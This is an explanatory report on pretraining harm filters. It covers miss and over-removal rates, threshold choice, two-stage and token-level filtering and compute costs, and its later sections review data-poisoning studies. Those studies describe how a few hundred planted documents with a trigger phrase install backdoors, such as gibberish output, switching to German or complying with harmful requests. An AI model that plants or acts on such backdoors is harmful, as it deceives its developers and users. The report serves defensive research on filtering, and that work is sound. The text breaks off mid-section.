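# Missed and wrongly removed documents in pretraining harm filters: what each error costs and where to set the threshold

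## What a pretraining harm filter does and the two ways it errs

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training. A developer gathers web pages, books, papers and computer code into a corpus, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). No one can read a corpus of that size before training, and some of it is text the developer would rather keep out, such as instructions for making weapons, abuse, and pages planted online to corrupt any model that trains on them. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant through fine-tuning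 (further training on a small set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning. Developers do much of their safety work at this stage.

A pretraining harm filter removes documents it classifies as harmful from the corpus before the model trains on them. This protection is durable because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But the filter has to sort billions of documents automatically, and it misclassifies some of them.

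### One document's way through the filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in a simple form. They work with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their filter targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Take a web page that explains how nerve agents act on the body. A harm scorer, which is a classifier or a simple rule, gives the page a number for how harmful it is, say 0.90. The filter then compares that number with a threshold that the developer has chosen. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, where this page would stay in the corpus. At 0.85 it would go. (Some filters score single tokens instead of whole documents, but the logic is the same.)

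Removing documents shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text may be weaker for that reason alone. The developer therefore replaces the removed text with other text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that it held as many examples as the unfiltered one. Matching the number of tokens is stricter, since documents differ in length.

The scorer can be almost any method that gives a document a number. The cheapest one that Chen and colleagues tried measures how densely terms from a list, such as the names of dangerous substances, occur in a document. They also tried a lightweight statistical classifier over pairs of words, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and a large language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) prompted with a written description of forbidden content. Another method compares an ordinary model with one specialised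 on harmful text. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document probably resembles the text that model was trained on. The prompted large model did best on their test documents, but running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small fine-tuned model instead.

### Misses and over-removals

A filter can leave in a harmful document (a miss, or false negative) or remove a harmless one (an over-removal, or false positive). The table shows both errors for an invented corpus of 10,000 documents.

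| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 240 | 60 (misses) | 300 |
| Harmless | 97 (over-removals) | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | 337 | 9,663 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of the corpus that is harmful before filtering, is 3% here, which is realistic for some kinds of harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classified between 2.1% and 4.1% of the pages in three widely used web corpora as toxic.

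Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, 240 out of 300, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes, 97 out of 9,700, or 1%. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful, 240 out of 337, or about 71%. Precision and the false positive rate both concern over-removal, but they can give very different impressions of the same filter. More than a quarter of the documents this filter removes are harmless, even though it removes only 1% of all harmless documents. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean. F1 is a poor guide for choosing a threshold because it fixes the relative weight of the two errors regardless of how serious each one is.

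A filter's operating point is its miss rate and false positive rate at a chosen threshold. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the filter now removes 285 of the 300 harmful documents and 485 of the harmless ones. Misses fall from 60 to 15, but the filter wrongly removes 388 more harmless documents than before. Unless the scorer changes, the developer can reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other.

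A better scorer can reduce both errors at once. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft compared two scorers on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled by hand: Perspective API, an existing service that rates the toxicity of text, and TTP, a detailed prompt that the team wrote for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. Perspective API reached a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, and TTP reached 0.87 and 0.79. Per hundred toxic pages, misses fell from 49 to 21 and over-removals from about 13 to about 12, so nearly all of the gain was in misses. On a second test set, of short texts, TTP again missed far fewer toxic items (9 per hundred against 45), but its over-removals rose from about 12 to about 35. Part of that difference may come from the operating point, meaning how readily each scorer flags text, and a single precision and recall pair for each scorer cannot separate this from a difference in scorer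 quality.

Filters wrongly remove harmless text about harmful subjects more often than other harmless text. Mendu and colleagues also trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on labels from TTP, and most of its false positives were pages that report an act of hate or violence without endorsing it. They class such pages as topical, a category that also includes clinical guidance on self-harm and academic work on conspiracy theories, and they argue that a filter should keep topical pages. In two of their three corpora, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by well over two to one. A filter with a low threshold would remove much of this material.

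### Errors against the label and errors against the effect

All of these rates depend on labels. A person or a model has to decide which documents count as harmful, and people do not always agree. The two experts in Mendu and colleagues' study reached an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. More careful labelling would help with disagreement, but a label would still be only a guess at what the document would teach the model, and the purpose of filtering is to change the model.

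A correct label doesn't always show whether removing a document would make the model safer. A page ranting about poisoning a city may be correctly labeled harmful but contain no usable facts, or only facts the model would learn from many other pages, so removing it achieves nothing. A methods section from an ordinary microbiology paper may be correctly labeled harmless and still supply a step that a weapon-maker needs. Keeping it counts as correct against the label but has the same effect as a miss.

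Chen and colleagues found this gap in their own filters. They first tested their scorers against labels, using documents that language models had written for the test. The harmless documents answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones answered questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The prompted large model had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. They then measured each filter's effect by training two models that differed only in the filter and comparing their scores. With the small fine-tuned model as the filter, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance. When they combined the small model with the prompted one in a two-step filter, accuracy was slightly higher than without a filter.

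The slight rise may be noise, but the lack of any fall is harder to dismiss because the added scorer performed best on the labelled test. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and that a written description may capture harm less well than labelled examples do. Whatever the reason, a two-point lead in F1 on synthetic text did not predict which filter would work. Mendu and colleagues, by contrast, trained no model on their filtered data, so their precision and recall measure only errors against the labels.

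Nobody yet has a dependable way to close the gap. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, research has not established which training content leads to which capabilities. Chen and colleagues propose that some future work replace the classifier with influence functions, which would score each training document by its estimated contribution to a given behaviour of the model.

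### Three targets

"Harmful" covers at least three kinds of text, and the two errors weigh differently for each.

A poisoned document is one that someone plants in the training data to teach a model a chosen behaviour. For example, an attacker might publish pages in which a rare phrase always precedes gibberish, so that the trained model outputs gibberish whenever a user types the phrase. Such a page may not look dangerous. If the scorer gives it a low score, a threshold low enough to catch it will also remove a lot of other text.

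Hazardous knowledge consists of facts and methods that could help someone cause serious harm. The model card for OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering for harmful content "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Such knowledge is difficult to filter because much of what a weapon-maker needs is general science. Chen and colleagues found that an over-aggressive CBRN filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

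The remaining target is dispositions, meaning tendencies such as toxicity, deception or compliance with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists propensities, along with knowledge and concepts, among the things that the choice of pretraining data might shape. Chen and colleagues describe, but have not tried, removing AI research papers on how a model could scheme or cheat on its training signal, and documents that encourage such conduct. They hope the resulting model would be less capable of these behaviours (a matter of knowledge) and also less inclined to them (a matter of disposition). A single document can bear on both knowledge and disposition.

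### The dispute over which error is worse

One view is that misses are the worse error because a handful of documents may be enough to teach a behaviour. If so, a filter with 99% recall may still leave enough of them in a corpus of billions. In the best-known supporting study, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 poisoned documents to install a hidden trigger in models in 2025. Misses are also hard to undo. Chen and colleagues note that unlearning methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model, often leave it recoverable or damage other capabilities. They also cite concurrent work by O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models were more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering is ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added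 later.

The opposing view is that over-removal is worse, because it leaves gaps in the model's knowledge and produces a model that handles harm badly. A model that has read little about suicide, extremism or fraud may fail to recognise them in a user's message. Mendu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, warn that indiscriminate filtering may also make a model's output more toxic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* qualifies its own figure with a similar caution that removal may also affect beneficial capabilities. Proponents of this view can also argue that filtering protects less than it seems to, because a model with a search tool can read at the time of use what the filter kept out of its training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges this limit but still ranks filtering among the most durable defences available.

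Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear which harm the filter is meant to prevent. Evidence that 250 documents can install a trigger does not show that 250 stray pages on virology make a model useful to a weapon-maker. There is also evidence that models need to read about hate speech to recognise it, but this does not imply that they need synthesis routes for nerve agents. The remaining empirical questions are whether harm grows with the number of harmful documents or with their share of the corpus, how much ordinary competence is lost when text near the boundary is removed, and which of the two kinds of damage post-training can repair.

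### What developers disclose

Developers publish little that would help outsiders judge where they now set their filters. The Beam report, for example, is detailed on other subjects but covers its harm filter in one paragraph. Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw web pages and kept 97 billion after removing exact duplicates. It found that standard text-quality filters would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens in its web data on mathematics, code and science, so it built separate filters for each field, with a formula for how much average quality a filter gains per share of tokens removed. It also reports that the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so readers can work out both error rates. In the paragraph on harm filtering, Reflection AI writes that it removed duplicates and sexually explicit or similar material,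 scrubbed sensitive personal data, and will add detection tailored to individual harms in future training. It doesn't give a threshold, an error rate or the share of text removed.

The larger companies are no more specific. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, matching against digital fingerprints of known material, and classifiers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes improvements in the model's alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data, but that passage doesn't explain what OpenAI changed. The card for the preceding model, GPT-5.6, mentions safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content.

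Anthropic (2026) uses the same phrase for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, describing cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering pornographic, violent and other harmful content "on a case-by-case basis". None of these descriptions includes a threshold or an error rate.

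AIAL's outside review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found the same vagueness in EU summaries across the industry. It graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness, and singled out wording such as "may use", which leaves unclear whether a company took the step. Stella Biderman, a researcher who has worked openly on filtering, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and concerns about copyright.

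The published numbers come from research. Chen and colleagues report a threshold, F1 scores and the effect on a trained model, which is more than any of the product documents include about their filters. But they measured the F1 scores on synthetic documents, and the threshold, 0.939, is specific to one scorer's scale, so another developer could not copy it and expect the same operating point.

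## How error rates become counts of documents and tokens

A filter's error rates mean little to a developer until they become numbers of documents, and the conversion depends heavily on how rare the harmful text is. Let a corpus hold N documents, a share b of them harmful (the base rate), and let a filter have recall r and false positive rate f. Then:

- misses = N × b × (1 − r)
- over-removals = N × (1 − b) × f
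- precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Precision does not depend on the size of the corpus. It is easier to calculate mentally as odds. The odds that a removed document is harmful equal the odds that a randomly chosen document is harmful, multiplied by r / f.

### A billion documents

In a hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, 100,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Broad categories of harm are much more common. Hate and violence, only one of the five kinds of harm that Mendu and colleagues counted, made up 0.2% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Narrower targets, such as synthesis routes for nerve agents or pages planted to corrupt a model, are presumably far rarer.

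Suppose the filter has 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It removes 98,000 harmful documents and misses 2,000. It also removes about 10 million of the 999.9 million harmless documents. Precision is about 1%, so the filter discards roughly a hundred harmless documents for each harmful one.

| | 100,000 harmful (0.01%) | 1,000,000 harmful (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Over-removals | 9,999,000 | 9,990,000 |
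| Precision | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Recall needed for fewer than 250 misses | above 99.75% | above 99.975% |

(The last row uses 250 because about that many poisoned documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in the 2025 experiment.)

With the same scorer, ten times as much harmful text raises precision ninefold and misses tenfold. Over-removals hardly change, because almost every document is harmless in both cases. The developer can reduce them only by lowering f. For half of the removed documents in the first column to be harmful, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one wrong removal per ten thousand harmless documents.

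Wrongly removed documents cluster around the filter's subject, so ten million of them could include a large part of this corpus's virology, even though they make up only 1% of the corpus. Losing a random 1% would have almost no effect on the model.

### From a test set to a corpus

Developers usually measure r and f on a labelled test set, which rarely resembles the corpus. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a keyword blocklist used to keep biology related to bioweapons out of the study's models. The blocklist holds 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from relevant papers, and it flags any document that contains at least two of them.

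The test set held 10,809 documents on the target subject and 19,521 others. The blocklist had a recall of 98.21%, a precision of 44.02% and an accuracy of 54.73% on this set. O'Brien and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, but it can be calculated from these figures. The blocklist caught about 10,616 on-target documents. At 44.02% precision, it must have flagged about 24,100 documents in all, so about 13,500 were off target. The false positive rate was therefore about 69% of the 19,521 off-target documents.

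A filter with that false positive rate would delete more than two thirds of the web, but the blocklist flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the actual pretraining corpus.

The composition of the test set explains the difference. Most of the off-target documents were general biology papers, or rewrites of them, and such papers are full of blocklisted terms. Another 6,637 were web pages that O'Brien and colleagues drew only from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so all of them were false positives. On a smaller test set without the web pages, precision was 58.28%, and the same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 53%.

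The recall figure has the same flaw. The blocklist had also flagged all 1,027 on-target web pages in the test set, so none could count as a miss. A web page that explains the same biology in plain words, with fewer than two blocklist terms, could not be in the test set. The recall of 98.21% therefore mainly describes scientific papers and rewrites of them, and recall on the open web is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real corpus, and think the false positive rates there are likely high.

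An estimate for the corpus needs a base rate, which nobody has measured. The table assumes 1%.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 409.9 million | reported |
| Share flagged | 8.42% (34.5 million) | reported |
| Share on target | 1% (4.1 million) | assumed |
| Recall | 98.21% | reported for the test set, assumed for the corpus |
| On-target documents flagged | 4.0 million | derived |
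| Over-removals | 30.5 million | derived |
| False positive rate | 7.5% | derived |
| Precision | 12% | derived |
| Misses | 73,000 | derived |

Under these assumptions, the false positive rate is about nine times lower on the corpus than on the test set, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. Precision is also nearly four times lower, because on-target documents are much rarer in the corpus. If only 0.1% of the corpus were on target, precision would be about 1%.

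Checks on real corpora also show low precision. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) ran an existing harm scorer over a web-scale corpus and treated scores of 3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 5, as harmful, which flagged 4.7% of distinct documents. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, then rescored samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 sampled documents with the top score, "severe", it confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. Documents with a score of 3 were the largest flagged group, and it moved 85% of those sampled below the threshold. Typical false positives were domain registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets.

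That audit covered only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful ones lie below the threshold, as Minder and colleagues point out. Missed documents are harder to audit because they are rare and spread through the other 95% of the corpus.

### Two-stage filters

A common remedy for low precision is to add a second, more careful scorer that checks only what the first one flagged. The filter removes a document only if both stages flag it. If the two stages err independently, their recalls multiply and so do their false positive rates:

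- recall = r₁ × r₂
- false positive rate = f₁ × f₂
- misses = N × b × (1 − r₁) + N × b × r₁ × (1 − r₂)

The two terms in the last line are the documents that the first stage misses and those that the second stage wrongly lets back in. The second stage can only add to the misses, because it never processes a document that the first stage passed.

Suppose a second stage rechecks the documents flagged by the filter in the billion-document example, with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Over-removals fall from 10 million to 200,000, and precision rises from 1% to 32%, but misses rise from 2,000 to 6,900. The second stage therefore restores 9.8 million harmless documents and 4,900 harmful ones, or about 2,000 harmless documents for each harmful one. That trade looks worthwhile if harm grows slowly with the number of harmful documents, but not if a few hundred are enough to cause it.

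The assumption that the two stages make independent errors is probably false. This has little effect on misses, which number between 5,000 and 7,000 however the errors overlap, but it could greatly increase over-removals. The harmless documents that reach the second stage are the ones that most resemble harmful text, so the second scorer will probably do worse on them than on ordinary pages. If it wrongly flags 20% of them instead of 2%, the filter wrongly removes 2 million documents and its precision is about 4%.

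O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter by sending the documents that a blocklist flagged to ModernBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. At a classifier threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The classifier stage kept 89% of the flagged documents, about 31 million, in the pretraining data.

The share of documents removed also limits recall, since a filter cannot remove more harmful documents than it removes in total. If 1% of the corpus were on target, removing 0.94% could give a recall of at most 94%, even with perfect precision. At least 246,000 on-target documents would then remain, more than three times as many as with the blocklist alone. If the true base rate is well below 1%, the share removed does not limit recall. This check requires a guess at the base rate but no labelled test set.

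Lowering the second-stage threshold recovers some of the recall. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining data, the smaller selected set that a model trains on late in pretraining, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding ModernBERT cut this to 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and to 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues preferred the stricter settings to keep misses low.

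The first stage needs high recall above all, but high recall is hard to establish. Mendu and colleagues used a deliberately broad prompt to cut a million web pages to about 50,000 candidates for closer study. In a trial, the prompt had caught all of the roughly 200 relevant pages. However, they had found those pages through search engines, and the true miss rate could still be above 1% even with no misses in 200 pages.

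### From documents to tokens

Models train on tokens, so document counts also need to be converted to token counts. The simplest way is to multiply by the average document length. Documents in the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used average about 1,200 tokens. At that length, the 10 million wrongly removed documents in the billion-document example amount to about 12 billion tokens.

Flagged documents may account for more tokens than the average document, though. In the study by Minder and colleagues, they made up 4.7% of distinct documents but 5.5% of training tokens. They may be longer, or the corpus may repeat them more often, since it includes some documents two to seven times based on their quality. If the filter misses a document that the corpus includes seven times, that one error puts seven copies into training.

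ModernBERT can process only about 8,000 tokens at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This rule makes the false positive rate rise with document length. If each harmless chunk has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a document of 10 chunks has a 10% chance of removal and a book of 100 chunks has a 63% chance. The real increase is probably smaller because chunks of one book resemble each other, but books and long papers are still the most likely to be wrongly removed.

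A document can also be only partly harmful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied a corpus of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Even if the classifier had labelled every document correctly, about half of the text it removed would have been non-medical.

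The same pattern produces misses. About 77% of documents contained some medical tokens, so removing 18% of documents would leave at least 59% of the original set with some medical text. Much of that text is surely trivial, such as a passing mention of an infection or a drug, but most of these pages would not be counted as misses at the document level.

Rathi and Radford therefore also tried scoring single tokens. Their filter either hides flagged tokens from the model or keeps them as context without training the model to predict them. They compared token filtering with document filtering by training models on data with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged the model's grasp of biology less than document filtering did.

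Token counts also let a developer set the threshold by deciding how much of the corpus to remove. *DETER* (2026) compares its method for suppressing a subject during pretraining with a filter of this kind, which removes the highest-scoring documents until they account for 20% of the corpus's tokens. On the test documents, this removed 99% of medical text at a precision of 0.45. The threshold with the best F1 score would have left in 15% of medical documents, about fifteen times as many.

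A precision of 0.45 at 99% recall is possible here because medical text makes up a large share of the corpus. If the test figures hold for the corpus, and for tokens as well as documents, that share is about 9% and the false positive rate is about 12%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall below 0.1% for a target that made up 0.01% of the corpus. The filter would still remove about 12% of the corpus, nearly all of it harmless.

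A developer can replace the removed text by repeating what is left. If the filter removes a share ρ of the tokens, matching the original token count takes 1 / (1 − ρ) passes over the rest, or 1.25 passes for a 20% cut. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass to match the unfiltered model's token count. Missed documents are repeated too, so at 1.25 passes the model trains on each of them 1.25 times on average. Minder and colleagues did not replace the flagged tokens. Their filtered model processed the flagged documents without learning to predict them, so it learned from 5.5% fewer tokens than the unfiltered one.

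The other option is to add fresh text, which is plentiful for general web text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a widely used quality pipeline keeps only 2.1% of its raw pool, and that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to lower-quality text. A developer could therefore relax the quality filter to replace the text that the harm filter removes. But this lower-quality text may contain more harmful material. Mendu and colleagues found about twice the share of toxic pages in raw Common Crawl as in C4, a cleaned corpus derived from it.

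Specialised text is scarcer than ordinary web pages, which don't replace lost biology papers. For one of their midtraining sets, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged and ModernBERT had then approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. This works only while enough approved documents remain, and the refill can include harmful documents that ModernBERT missed.

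### What scoring costs

A classifier with p parameters needs about 2p arithmetic operations per token. Training a model with P parameters took about 8.32P operations per token in the runs by O'Brien and colleagues. Their classifier, ModernBERT, has 395 million parameters and their models had 6.9 billion, so running the classifier on every token would have used about 1.4% of the training compute. Scoring used about 0.25% because only a small part of the corpus went from the blocklist to the classifier.

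The 0.83% that O'Brien and colleagues report includes building the filter. About half of that went on generating synthetic examples to train the classifier. The filter's share looks larger in GPU time, since the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with some 15,600 for training one model. Part of the difference may come from GPUs sitting idle during the keyword search, which runs on CPUs. A developer also needs to score a corpus only once, however many models train on it.

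Minder and colleagues used 579 GPU-hours to score 1.15 trillion tokens. At that rate, scoring the 500 billion tokens they trained on would have taken about 250 GPU-hours, or 4% of the 6,300 GPU-hours needed to train their 3-billion-parameter model. The percentage shrinks as the trained model grows, because the scorer can stay the same size, so a good scorer takes the smallest share of compute for developers of the largest models.

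The need to save compute pushes developers towards early stages that use less of it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a filter that selects factual documents to keep. Running an 8-billion-parameter classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. A series of smaller stages cut the compute more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. If the early stages of a harm filter lost 5% of 100,000 harmful documents, 5,000 would be missed without ever reaching the best scorer.

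A smaller scorer can also be worse in ways that don't show up in its test score. That filter's developers compared the large classifier with one a sixteenth of its size. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents very differently, especially those that the large one scored highest. Adding those documents to the training data gave the most consistent benchmark gains, and the developers concluded that the small classifier had been rejecting valuable text.

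## Whether a few hundred missed documents can change a model

In the billion-document example, a filter with 98% recall missed 2,000 harmful documents, eight times as many as the 2025 experiment needed to install a hidden trigger. Whether those 2,000 would also change a model depends on how similar ordinary missed documents are to planted ones.

### What 250 planted documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Each planted document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger phrase, and gibberish made of several hundred random tokens.

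They trained models from scratch at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that much data. For each of these eight set-ups, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each number of documents, which makes 72 models.

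The effect was measured by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 documents the increase passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This roughly twentyfold difference hardly affected the outcome. The models also learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of planted documents in each run, and the numbers were most alike in the runs with 500.

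Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be detected at that stage, because a model without safety training complies anyway. So the main experiment doesn't cover the kind of behaviour that most concerns developers of harm filters.

They did test a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of planted samples the model had processed. But the number needed rose when many planted samples shared a training batch, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over several separate updates. When batches contained only planted samples, a high success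 rate took four batches, or about 4,100 samples, whether the model had completed a quarter of its original training or nearly all of it. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of scattering the documents. The more general finding is that the required number barely depends on the amount of clean text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, mattered much more. Lowering it sixteenfold raised the number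 needed from 20 to 90.

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia experiments, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps, and at different speeds for backdoors that had all started near 100%. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. If the effects of ordinary missed documents fade in the same way, a document missed in the midtraining data would matter more than one missed early in pretraining, because less clean text follows it.

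### Counts and percentages

Earlier work had measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and in most runs poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Because every model had the same amount of data, a fixed percentage was also a fixed number of poisoned tokens, and the results could not separate the effect of one from the other.

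Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor worked about as well with 0.01% of the pretraining data poisoned as with 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens, which is between these two amounts, so the studies roughly agree on how much text the attack needs.

The share and the count give very different thresholds when extrapolated to a modern corpus. In 20 trillion tokens, a share of 0.001% would be 200 million tokens, or more than 100,000 documents, while the count would still be about 250 documents. The choice of measure therefore determines whether a filter that leaves 2,000 planted documents in such a corpus is safe or useless. The 2025 results favour the count, but only up to 260 billion tokens. Beam trained on about 90 times as many, and there appears to be no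 published test of a near-constant count at that scale or on models above 13 billion parameters.

### From planted documents to missed ones

If a few hundred harmful documents can change a model however large the corpus is, a filter protects the model only if its recall is nearly perfect. The evidence reasonably supports this for planted documents. Extending it to ordinary misses requires assuming that the missed documents all teach the same thing, that the rest of the corpus doesn't counteract them, that a result for a simple backdoor also holds for other behaviours, and that the change survives post-training.

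The 250 planted documents were all designed to teach a model to link one phrase to one kind of response. Two thousand ordinary misses might include racist rants, fraud tutorials and pages on toxins, with no common phrase or response for a model to learn.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, tested how much a shared trigger matters, though only in fine-tuning. They instructed a small model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, mixed with ordinary lists for other users, and it began to answer Michael in German. When they removed the names from the prompts, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. This is an extreme case because the training text never displayed the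 behaviour, so a trigger may matter less for documents that do.

Models can also learn from documents that have no trigger, but repetition still matters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. What counted was the number of documents per fact. If 2,000 missed documents cover 1,000 different subjects, each subject gets two, which is close to the bottom of that range. (False facts may be a poor guide to true ones, which fit with the rest of what a model has learned.)

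The rest of the corpus doesn't counteract planted documents, because their trigger phrase occurs nowhere else and no other text shows the model a different response to it. But a missed page of vaccine misinformation is outnumbered by thousands of accurate pages on the same subject.

It might seem that clean text should weaken a backdoor too. Clarke and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. Five thousand of the number lists written for Michael had no effect on their own, but with 100,000 clean lists added, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Unrelated clean text did not have this effect. Their explanation is a small regression model. Every planted example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the data leave open which of the two goes with German, and training attributes it to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out.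 The share L of the behaviour that the model shows in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one. The constant a represents how strongly training resists a change tied to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists a change tied to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 planted examples, L is 3% with no clean examples and 76% with 100,000 closely matched ones.

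Clean text strengthens a backdoor by separating the trigger from ordinary prompts, so this mechanism works only if there is a trigger. Most ordinary misses have none, and without one, clean text on the same subject trains the model towards a different response.

Some misses only make the data slightly worse, and their share of the corpus is the better measure of their effect. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training data without targeting any particular behaviour. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law, C × ε^a. In a smooth model of training, a would be 2, because the clean model is at the minimum of its loss curve, where a small shift barely raises the loss and the damage grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder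 and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry much of the signal. For any positive exponent, the damage shrinks towards zero as the share does, so a few hundred documents in a corpus of billions would have no noticeable effect of this kind.

**The result carries over to other behaviours.** Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest pretraining test without a trigger, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They added short comments that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

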